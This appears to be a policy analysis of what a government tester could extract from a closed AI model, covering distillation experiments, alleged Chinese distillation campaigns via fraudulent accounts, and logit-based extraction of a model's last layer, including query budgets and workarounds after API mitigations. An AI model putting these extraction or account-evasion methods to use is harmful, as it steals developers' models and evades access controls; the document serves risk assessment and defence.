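| What the student trained on | Score on JEEBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.3% |
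| Final answers | 21.6% |
| Answers and summaries | 24.0% |
| Answers and reconstructed reasoning | 36.3% |
| Answers and R1's full reasoning | 43.7% |

Training the student model on answers, with or without summaries, made it worse. The researchers also trained another model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from the visible answers and summaries. Training the student on this reconstructed reasoning gave about half the benefit of training it on the real traces.

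In the same experiment on GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model, collecting 10,000 responses cost $173. The student's score rose from 38.8% with 5,000 queries to 43.7% with 10,000, but only to 44.5% with 15,000, so the gains again shrank quickly.

That result overstates OpenAI's loss, because the student also scored 43.7% when it learned from R1's traces alone, and anyone can download R1. On another mathematics benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini's answers added about four points. The closed model could add little because R1 is roughly as strong. When the copier had only a weak reasoning model of its own, the closed model's answers raised the JEEBench score from 19.7% to 31.6%. The loss from hidden-reasoning access therefore depends heavily on how far the tested model is ahead of the models the rival already has.

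Hiding the reasoning probably protects agent runs less. The tester's software has to receive each command to carry it out, so the transcript still includes every action the model took and its result.

### A worked example with 20,000 transcripts

Suppose a proposed agreement allows a suite of 2,000 tasks, each run 10 times. Repeated runs are reasonable because a model may fail a task once and solve it the next time. The suite would produce 20,000 transcripts, 20 times the size of the s1 set.

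Now suppose each task is an agent run of 50 turns, which is realistic because most of the successful runs in *SWE-Master* (2026) took between 20 and 60. If an exchange is one message to the model and its reply, the suite contains 1,000,000 exchanges. At 49,000 tokens a run, it contains about a billion tokens.

| Unit | Amount in the suite | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,000 | 3% of the questions collected for s1 |
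| Transcripts | 20,000 | 20 times the final s1 set, but a tenth of *Open-SWE-Traces* |
| Exchanges | 1,000,000 | Over six times the 150,000 that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek |
| Tokens | About 1 billion | 5% of the 20 billion used to fine-tune the open model Olmo 3 |

The same test suite looks trivial if you count its tasks and alarming if you count its exchanges, so an official could cite an accurate count to justify either approving or blocking the agreement.

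"Twenty times s1" is an exaggeration because it compares raw transcripts with a selected set. Muennighoff and colleagues chose from 59,029 traces. The suite offers about a third as many, and they cover far fewer distinct questions. But evaluation designers usually choose difficult and varied tasks, so part of the selection is already done.

Counting exchanges exaggerates how much capability a query allowance could transfer. Fifty exchanges make up a single attempt at one task, and most add only a short command and its result. Interconnects judged that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

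Tokens are the best single measure, provided both sides count them the same way. An agent normally rereads the whole transcript at every turn. If each turn adds k tokens, a run of n turns contains nk tokens of distinct text, but the model processes

k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 50 turns that is 25.5 times as many, so the suite's billion tokens become about 25 billion on the host's meter. Only the billion is training material, and some of it is text the teacher didn't write, such as the contents of files it opened. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in its estimate for the alleged Chinese campaigns. A similar figure for this suite would make sense only if it included the rereading, since each turn adds about 1,000 new tokens. An agreement that caps "tokens" without saying which kind could be 25 times looser or tighter than one side thinks.

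Some of the 20,000 transcripts would not be worth training on, most obviously those from failed runs. In the 2024 hacking test, o1 succeeded in 35% of attempts and solved 45% of the challenges at least once. At those rates, the suite would yield 7,000 successful transcripts from 900 tasks.

Repeated solutions also need to be discounted, because training on a tenth solution to the same problem adds less than training on a first solution to a new one. The collection in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* has slightly under three transcripts per task. Keeping three for each solved task here leaves at most 2,700 transcripts. A much stronger model might solve 90% of the tasks at least three times, which would leave 5,400.

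Finally, a laboratory building a commercial product gains little from training on transcripts about topics such as handling pathogens or attacking obsolete software. If half the tasks are of that kind, which is only a guess, 1,350 to 2,700 useful transcripts remain, or roughly 70 to 130 million tokens.

That is about a tenth of the original number, but similar to the 1,800 curated transcripts in *From Patches to Trajectories* and the 2,300 correct ones in *SWE-Dev*. So even after heavy discounting, the suite could probably improve a weaker model at the skills it tests. The suite is far too small for anything like DeepSeek's distillation, which used at least 300 times as many samples. If the tasks were single questions instead of agent runs, with traces as long as DeepSeek's, the full 20,000 would total only about 107 million tokens before any discount.

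The discount for failure may be too large, since nearly half the s1 traces were wrong and the student model learned from them anyway. The discount for topic depends on who writes the tasks. A tester that chose its own tasks could fill the suite with software problems that suit its student model, and they would look like a legitimate test of coding ability.

The number of queries is therefore not enough to judge an allowance by. In a related study of defences against copying, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that the same defence could count as effective or ineffective depending on what they assumed about the copier's query budget, its data budget and how it could interact with the model.

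### What the estimate cannot settle

The estimate is a poor guide to how much an evaluation would shrink the American lead. Most of the students in these experiments had 32 billion weights or fewer and started well behind their teachers. A leading Chinese laboratory would be training a much larger model that is already good at the same tasks. Training that raises a weak student's benchmark score by 20 or 30 points could produce a barely measurable gain in a strong one.

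Developers also disagree about how much distillation contributes to a leading model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reports in *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) that developers of this year's leading models widely use it after initial training. But Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at the developer Zyphra that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Interconnects adds that this training has to use the student model's own attempts, which no teacher model can supply and which take a lot of computing power to generate. If Beren and Interconnects are right, test transcripts would save a rival some of the preparation but little of the main expense.

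Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up, though catching up can make it easier to overtake the rival later by other means. Every distilled student in the AIME table scored below its teacher. However, Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus.

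To measure the loss directly, a laboratory would have to train the same leading model twice, once with a rival's transcripts and once without. No leading laboratory is known to have published such a comparison.

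## What the alleged Chinese distillation campaigns show

American developers and government agencies accuse Chinese AI companies of collecting outputs from American models on a large scale and training on them. The published experiments mostly used small student models, while the accused companies already build strong models, so the allegations are a useful check on those experiments. If the allegations are true, they show which outputs a company with strong models thinks are worth collecting, and how many.

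An accusation of distillation usually combines three claims: that a company collected another model's outputs, that it trained its own model on them, and that this training accounts for much of its model's ability. The public evidence is fairly strong for the first claim, thinner for the second, and weak for the third.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft soon claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained it on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). The two companies began investigating how DeepSeek had obtained its data. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

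In a memo to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees bypass its access restrictions through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests. OpenAI said the employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation, according to the passages that The News quoted.

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

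| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | Why Anthropic named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
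| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Request metadata and infrastructure pointed to it, and the timing fitted its published product plans |

Anthropic also based its attributions on IP addresses and, in some cases, on information from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own services. It expressed high confidence in all three. DeepSeek, the best known of the three laboratories, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths.

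In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which a busy customer might easily use. A developer would have trouble noticing such a campaign without linking the accounts.

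Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity up to August. WDEZ reported that the company had by then disrupted campaigns from seven China-based laboratories, including one at the phone maker Xiaomi. At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

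The American think tank SCSP added up Anthropic's figures for the four largest named campaigns and reported at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes these as Anthropic's allegations, which nobody has independently checked.

### The joint advisory

The US government took up the accusation in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a much more detailed document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

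The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Most of the companies allegedly sought help with software engineering, agentic tasks or reasoning. DeepSeek's alleged requests were broader and included legal work, question answering and creative writing. Alibaba allegedly wanted customer-service dialogue and image creation as well as coding.

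The agencies go further than the developers by calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak, because a company may collect many model outputs even if they are cheap and only moderately useful. Judging whether distillation is the core would require comparing it with the models' other inputs, such as the companies' own data, research and computing power.

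The advisory also says that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this alleges awareness, not direction, and that even the awareness is hedged. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) likewise treats the awareness as an inference without direct evidence. If Beijing knew and let the companies continue, its promise to keep test transcripts away from them would be less reassuring. But tolerating what companies do is very different from using official testers to collect data for them.

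### Where the advisory's dates do not fit

The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of them did not exist when DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025.

| American model on the list | Released | First DeepSeek version it could plausibly have helped train |
|---|---|---|
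| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | The V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | The R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | The V3.1 update of September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

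(The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", probably refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.)

Perhaps the agencies used "R1" and "V3" to mean whole families of models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, after which some developers claimed that the model had learned from Gemini, and the company kept releasing V3 versions until December. Under that reading, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have been among the sources, but only if the collection continued well past mid-2025. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the advisory's description of R1 as a model released in early 2025.

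The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies write that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025, three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. They may mean M2.1, which followed in December. One Google image model appears twice in the list for Moonshot, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. Whoever compiled these lists apparently didn't check them closely against the companies' releases.

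The companies may still have collected the outputs, but the evidence undercuts the advisory's claim about DeepSeek's costs. The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for training the original V3, and DeepSeek's report on the model says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Of the 12 models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small version of GPT-4o were available in time to contribute to V3.

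The advisory's list for DeepSeek also does little to support the original suspicion about R1. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. Before R1, the only OpenAI models that wrote such traces were o1 and its variants, and the list does not include them.

The dates are also in dispute for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in mid-July 2026. On 22 July, Kratsios wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). The advisory later repeated the charge. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered sarcastically that the company must have trained a leading model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July (quoted in Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*,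 2026).

Xian's count of 15 days is too low because it starts on 1 July, when Fable 5 became available again. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a government restriction on the model to 12 June, so customers could apparently use it before then. That leaves at least 34 days between Fable 5's first availability and K3's release. A company also doesn't need to train a whole model in that time, because it can add a teacher model's outputs late in training.

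Still, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the timing. Training on a teacher's answers usually comes early in a long refinement process, most of which would have been over by June. Moonshot may have collected Fable 5's outputs and even trained on some, but they are unlikely to be the reason K3 is good.

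### How China and the companies replied

The Chinese government gave its first direct response after the accusation about K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the charges lack evidence and legal backing, and cited the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It also said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Deccan Chronicle reported this counter-accusation on 27 July in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

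The ministry rejected the joint advisory the day after it was published, calling distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The state newspaper Global Times published the statement with a warning from unnamed experts that restricting normal exchanges over models and safety testing would damage safety evaluation (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

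The companies have said much less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February allegations when TechInformed reported on them, and none of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web's questions. DeepSeek did tell the peer reviewers of its R1 paper in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although its base model had learned from web pages, some of which would contain AI-written text.

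The charge of a double standard has some merit. American laboratories do train on Chinese outputs. Thinking Machines, for example, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* noted that American developers also face lawsuits from authors and artists over their training data. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, and Thinking Machines could legally learn from them, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. The ministry's reply defends the technique but doesn't address the allegation that companies used false accounts to get the data.

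### How good the evidence is

Several kinds of evidence indicate that Chinese companies collected the outputs. Anthropic cites technical records and the identities of particular employees, and Just Security says OpenAI's separate account of DeepSeek corroborates the pattern. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the Senate there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies using distillation to extract American capabilities (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

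The exact counts deserve less trust. Outsiders cannot check how the accusers, who hold the records, decided which exchanges to include. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary work, since the advisory says MiniMax's staff also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write MiniMax's own software. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

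It is harder to show that a company trained on the answers it collected. A developer can see a customer's questions and the model's answers, but not what the customer does with those answers. The customer might be comparing models or building a product. Latent Space's *Latent.Space x Interconnects x Ahead of AI Substack Live* lists the difficulty of inferring training intent from such traffic among its topics.

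The content of the prompts narrows the possibilities, though. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude at scale to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which has few obvious uses except making training data. Anthropic also says it watched MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model it later released.

Some Chinese models also introduce themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's outputs, which would make a model likely to reproduce phrases common in them. But a model could also have learned these phrases from the web, where they are now widespread, so this is weak evidence at best. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that some of the accused companies trained on some of the outputs, but it doesn't establish how much they used or in which models.

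### How much distillation explains

Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner was more cautious, saying that distillation probably helps Chinese developers somewhat but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up, and that the public evidence does not show how much it helps. Distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development.

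Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but he doubted that distillation was a crucial factor in the laboratories' abilities. In August 2026, he argued that distillation was becoming less important because developers now get more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning. Both assessments of distillation's importance are one informed person's opinion, not measurements.

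The investor Kevin Xu, who visited most of China's leading laboratories, offers a different explanation in his newsletter Interconnected (unrelated to Interconnects). He thinks some independent laboratories distil because they lack good training data and China has no developed industry selling it. Large technology companies have data from their other businesses, so they need distillation less. On this view, cutting off distillation would temporarily set back a few laboratories, since a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chip-making equipment.

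The accusation against Alibaba doesn't fit this explanation well. Xu wrote that Anthropic had not caught any of the big technology companies, but Anthropic's largest allegation is against one of them. Having plenty of data from shopping and video apps may not help much with coding agents, where Claude was strong.

Benchmark trends don't settle the question either. SCSP reproduces an index of more than 50 benchmarks, on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. So most of the catching up happened before the campaigns that the accusers describe in detail. This is only weak evidence against calling distillation the core of Chinese development, because earlier collection could have gone unnoticed and the gap might have widened further without the later campaigns. SCSP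 cautions that convergence does not establish causation.

Distillation probably matters most where the teacher model is far ahead. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American laboratories have a large lead. A company entering such a field can use a leading model's answers to get started, before doing the harder work itself. A test in a subject where the host's model has an unusual lead could therefore give away more than a longer test in one where the rival's models are nearly as good.

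### Comparing the campaigns with the experiments

Much of the apparent gap in size between the alleged campaigns and the smaller experiments comes from counting the campaigns in exchanges. If an agent run takes 50 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges amount to 260,000 runs and Alibaba's 28.8 million to 576,000. The largest published collection of coding transcripts mentioned earlier has more than 200,000, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train its distilled models. Lambert puts the usual size of a fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. The alleged campaigns would therefore be large enough to supply a substantial part of one stage of training, which is roughly what the experiments would suggest.

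The token estimate may need a similar correction. If most of the 16.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax came from agent runs, each might have added only about 1,000 tokens of new text. The total would then be about 16 billion tokens instead of 150 to 400 billion, which is slightly less than the 20 billion used to fine-tune Olmo 3.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look small by any of these standards. DeepSeek collected more judgements than that from V3 for a single set of preferences. The exchanges could support some experiments but would hardly be enough to train a new model.

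The scale of the other campaigns suggests that their organisers did not think a few thousand transcripts would be enough. This fits the earlier estimate for the 20,000-transcript suite, whose million exchanges would equal about a day and a half of Alibaba's alleged campaign. The comparison is limited evidence, however, because a company with cheap access may collect far more than it needs.

The campaigns also support the experiments' findings on hidden reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, eventually tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without that reasoning. Companies would be unlikely to attempt this if final answers served them just as well. A host that withholds reasoning traces from a tester therefore withholds something rivals apparently want.

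### What carries over to a government tester

The American companies struggled mainly to identify who was sending the requests. The accused laboratories allegedly spread them over thousands of false accounts and went through resellers, so that no single customer stood out. A government tester works under its own name, so the host knows which account it uses, can count every run and token, and can stop answering when the allowance runs out. A usage cap can therefore work well against a tester, even though it would be almost useless against a disguised campaign.

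The methods for recognising distillation would work poorly on a government's testers, because an honest evaluation looks much like a distillation campaign. Anthropic's warning signs are heavy use concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and subjects valuable for training. A tester who runs the same coding tasks ten times each shows all three. The host would learn more from what the prompts ask the model to do. Asking it to grade another model's answers, or to explain the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, contributes little to a test of what it can do.

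The host can also prove that the tester received the transcripts, whereas a company accused of running false accounts can always deny receiving them. But proving that someone then trained on the transcripts is as hard as it is in the commercial cases. If a Chinese model improved at cyber tasks some months after a joint test, the host would struggle to separate the effect of the transcripts from that of the developer's own work.

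The allegations are also weak evidence about how official testers would behave. The six companies in the advisory are commercial developers, and none is a listed member of CnAISDA, the network that would probably do China's testing. However, one of the six, Z.AI, is connected to the network through Tsinghua, where the company, formerly called Zhipu, has its roots. A host that takes the advisory seriously has reason to ask about that link.

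A tester might also start with good prompts, which the accused companies had to work to get. Lambert writes that these are now often the hardest part of a fine-tuning set to obtain, especially tasks that come with carefully built environments for an agent to work in. A serious evaluation suite consists of such tasks, so a tester who already has one needs only the model's answers to complete a fine-tuning set.

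If a model is already on general sale, a supervised test would add little to what Chinese laboratories are alleged to have collected. If they have collected 44.8 million exchanges from Claude, another million from a test would add about 2%. The tester's transcripts would matter more if American developers got better at blocking disguised customers, because few other sources would remain.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that eager for the newest outputs would also value transcripts from an unreleased model.

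## Recovering a model's architecture from its outputs

Distillation copies what a model can do, but a rival might also want architectural details, which developers of closed models rarely publish. A tester who sees a model's raw output scores can work out the exact width of its last layer and most of that layer's weights. Nobody has shown how to recover the earlier layers of a large model this way, and estimates of total size remain rough.

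### Why the scores give away the width

A language model's last layer computes the scores by multiplying a list of h internal values, called the hidden state, by a matrix W. The matrix has one row of h weights for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W·g

Here g is the hidden state and z is the list of l scores. The width h is typically a few thousand, while l is often a hundred thousand or more, so a list of 100,000 scores may depend on only about 4,000 numbers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to attack commercial models.

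A toy model with four tokens and h = 2 shows how the attack works.

| Token | Its row in W | Score, prompt A (g = 2, 1) | Score, prompt B (g = 1, 3) | Score, prompt C (g = 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| water | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| milk | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| care | 2, −1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The tester sees the scores but not W or the hidden states. Each score for prompt C equals the score for A minus the score for B, so C adds nothing new. The scores for any further prompt would also be some multiple of A's plus some multiple of B's. The tester can conclude that h is 2, even though each list contains four numbers.

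With a real model, the tester collects somewhat more than h lists, stacks them in a matrix Q and computes its singular values. Each singular value measures how much the lists vary along one independent direction. In exact arithmetic, h of these values would be positive and the rest would be zero. Because computers round numbers, the rest come out tiny instead. The tester therefore looks for the sharpest drop from one value to the next.

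Carlini and colleagues checked this on open models. The drop gave the correct width of 8,192 for LLaMA 65B, and 2,047 for a Pythia model whose true width is 2,048. The only larger error was for GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768 because the model barely uses the other 11 dimensions at its normal precision.

Logprobs work as well as logits for this purpose, because the tester can remove the constant that separates them by subtracting each list's average.

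### Why the layer comes out incomplete

The same lists of scores also contain most of W. In the toy model, writing the scores for prompts A and B side by side gives

```
[ 2   1 ]         [ 2  1 ]
[ 1   3 ]  =  W · [ 1  3 ]
[ 3   4 ]
[ 3  -1 ]
```

The small matrix on the right holds the two hidden states, which the tester cannot see, so the tester knows only the product of W and an unknown 2-by-2 matrix. For a real model, the singular value calculation likewise produces W·G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix.

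More queries would not remove the uncertainty. For any invertible G,

W·g = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·g)

Replacing the last layer W with W·G, and altering the hidden states to match, would leave the model's scores unchanged for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues proved that this ambiguity never disappears completely in a transformer, the standard design for language models. But the ambiguity is small compared with the layer. If h is 4,096 and l is 100,000, G has about 17 million weights, or 4% of W's roughly 410 million.

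The tester can narrow down W further because most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer. The hidden states then lie on a sphere, and multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. The tester can fit that ellipsoid to the scores to determine W except for a rotation or reflection, which roughly halves the number of unknowns. Carlini and colleagues did this for a model with 14 million weights, but they considered it impractical for large commercial models because the computation grows so fast with h.

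### What the 2024 attacks recovered

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned the five highest logprobs and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a certain word. The attack combined these two features. A large bias B on four tokens pushes them into the top five, next to the token R that the model would have chosen anyway. If y is a returned logprob, each boosted token i satisfies

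zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each query therefore gives four scores relative to R, and repeating the query with other tokens fills in the rest of the list. OpenAI allowed the researchers to try this on five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
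| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish two of them. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, for $16 in total. After allowing for the unknown G, the typical error in a recovered weight was no more than about 0.0007. By comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in tests on open models.

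Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make the count too high. Their measurement was therefore less exact than those of Carlini and colleagues, whose published results neither confirm nor contradict the guess.

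After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the logprobs it returns, and Google also changed its service. The attack was still possible after these changes but required more queries. A customer who can set a bias but sees no logprobs can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, then work out the token's score from the bias needed. The most precise version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score, up from a quarter of a query before the changes. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that recovers the full list of scores when customers cannot set a bias.

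### How many queries a tester would need

Suppose the model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A tester who receives the full list of scores for each prompt needs slightly more than 4,096 lists. A tester who learns only a few scores per query can find the width from part of each list, as long as that part covers more than 4,096 tokens. Finding the width this way takes about 4,100 scores for each of 4,100 prompts, or 16.8 million scores. Recovering the whole layer takes all 100,000 scores for each prompt, or about 410 million.

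| What the tester can use | Queries for the width | Queries for the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| Bias and top-five logprobs (four scores per query) | 4.2 million | About 100 million |
| Bias only (3.7 queries per score) | 62 million | 1.5 billion |

If the tester can see full logits, an ordinary test allowance provides far more queries than needed. The 20,000-transcript suite described earlier contains about a million exchanges. The tester might not even need a separate query for each list of scores, because a model computes a new list for every token it writes. A 5,000-token answer would produce 5,000 lists. Lists from one continuous text may overlap more than lists from random prompts, so the tester might need a few such answers.

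But the amount of data would be conspicuous. At four bytes a score, 4,100 full lists take up about 1.6 gigabytes, while an evaluation's text might take up a few gigabytes at most.

The restricted attacks are a greater risk to the host than their query counts make them seem. Four million queries is several times what the example suite uses, but each query is short. At roughly nine tokens per query, the figure Carlini and colleagues reported for gpt-3.5-turbo, finding the width would take about 38 million tokens and recovering the whole layer about 920 million. A cap of a billion tokens would allow both.

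A cap on queries doesn't reliably work either. Carlini and colleagues found they could make the model repeat one token and read four new scores at each repetition. With ten repetitions per query, finding the width would take about 420,000 queries, less than half the exchanges in the example suite. The host can better protect the model by disabling the bias setting or keeping it from affecting the logprobs.

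### Why the method stops at one layer

The layers below the last one are nonlinear, so their outputs don't stay in a small flat space that singular values can measure. Researchers have recovered whole networks from queries, but only small ones with a simple kind of nonlinearity, and the methods needed inputs that the attacker could adjust by tiny amounts. A language model accepts only whole tokens, contains parts these methods cannot handle, and is far larger. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer.

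*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that part of the obstacle is that the outputs lack information. In a toy model of width 64, the inputs to the block below the last layer varied in only 8 of the 64 possible directions. Weights that acted only on the other 56 directions never affected an output, so 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix (87.5%) could change without any visible effect. Khilar also widened the block without changing any output by adding two internal units whose effects cancelled out.

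The 87.5% follows directly from how little of the space the toy inputs used, so it is not an estimate for a real model. Khilar leaves open whether the result can be proved for realistic models. The argument also applies only to recovering the original weights. A rival that wanted a working copy could use any version with identical outputs, but finding one is too difficult today.

Khilar's experiments also suggest that adding random noise to the scores would protect the weights much better than the width. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but Khilar still recovered the correct width when the noise was as large as the scores. A developer could hide the width with a trick that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated on GPT-2 Small. They added extra dimensions filled with weak random values, which made a 768-wide model appear to be 1,024 wide while barely changing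 its predictions.

Even a complete last layer is a small part of a large model. The 410 million weights in the example would be about 6% of a model with 7 billion weights, and a layer twice as wide would be less than 0.1% of a model with a trillion weights.

### Estimating total size from speed, price and memory

Other methods estimate the total number of weights without any scores. Larger models usually cost more to run and generate text more slowly, so Epoch AI estimated the sizes of closed models from their speed and price, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. One estimate was about 200 billion weights. Alan D. Thompson, who compiles tables of model sizes, quotes Epoch AI's warning that the figure "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

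Price is a weak guide to a model's size because it is partly a business decision. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared large open models and found that neither the total number of weights nor the number used for each token fully determined the price. These two numbers can differ greatly because many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights are used for each token.

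Factual recall is a more direct guide to total size. A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it has to store the founding year of an obscure college, and storing facts takes weights. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists, and fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models of known size:

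A = 0.159 · log₁₀ N + c

A is the share of questions answered correctly, N is the number of weights and c is a constant. Because the relationship is logarithmic, an increase of five percentage points in A roughly doubles the estimate of N. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

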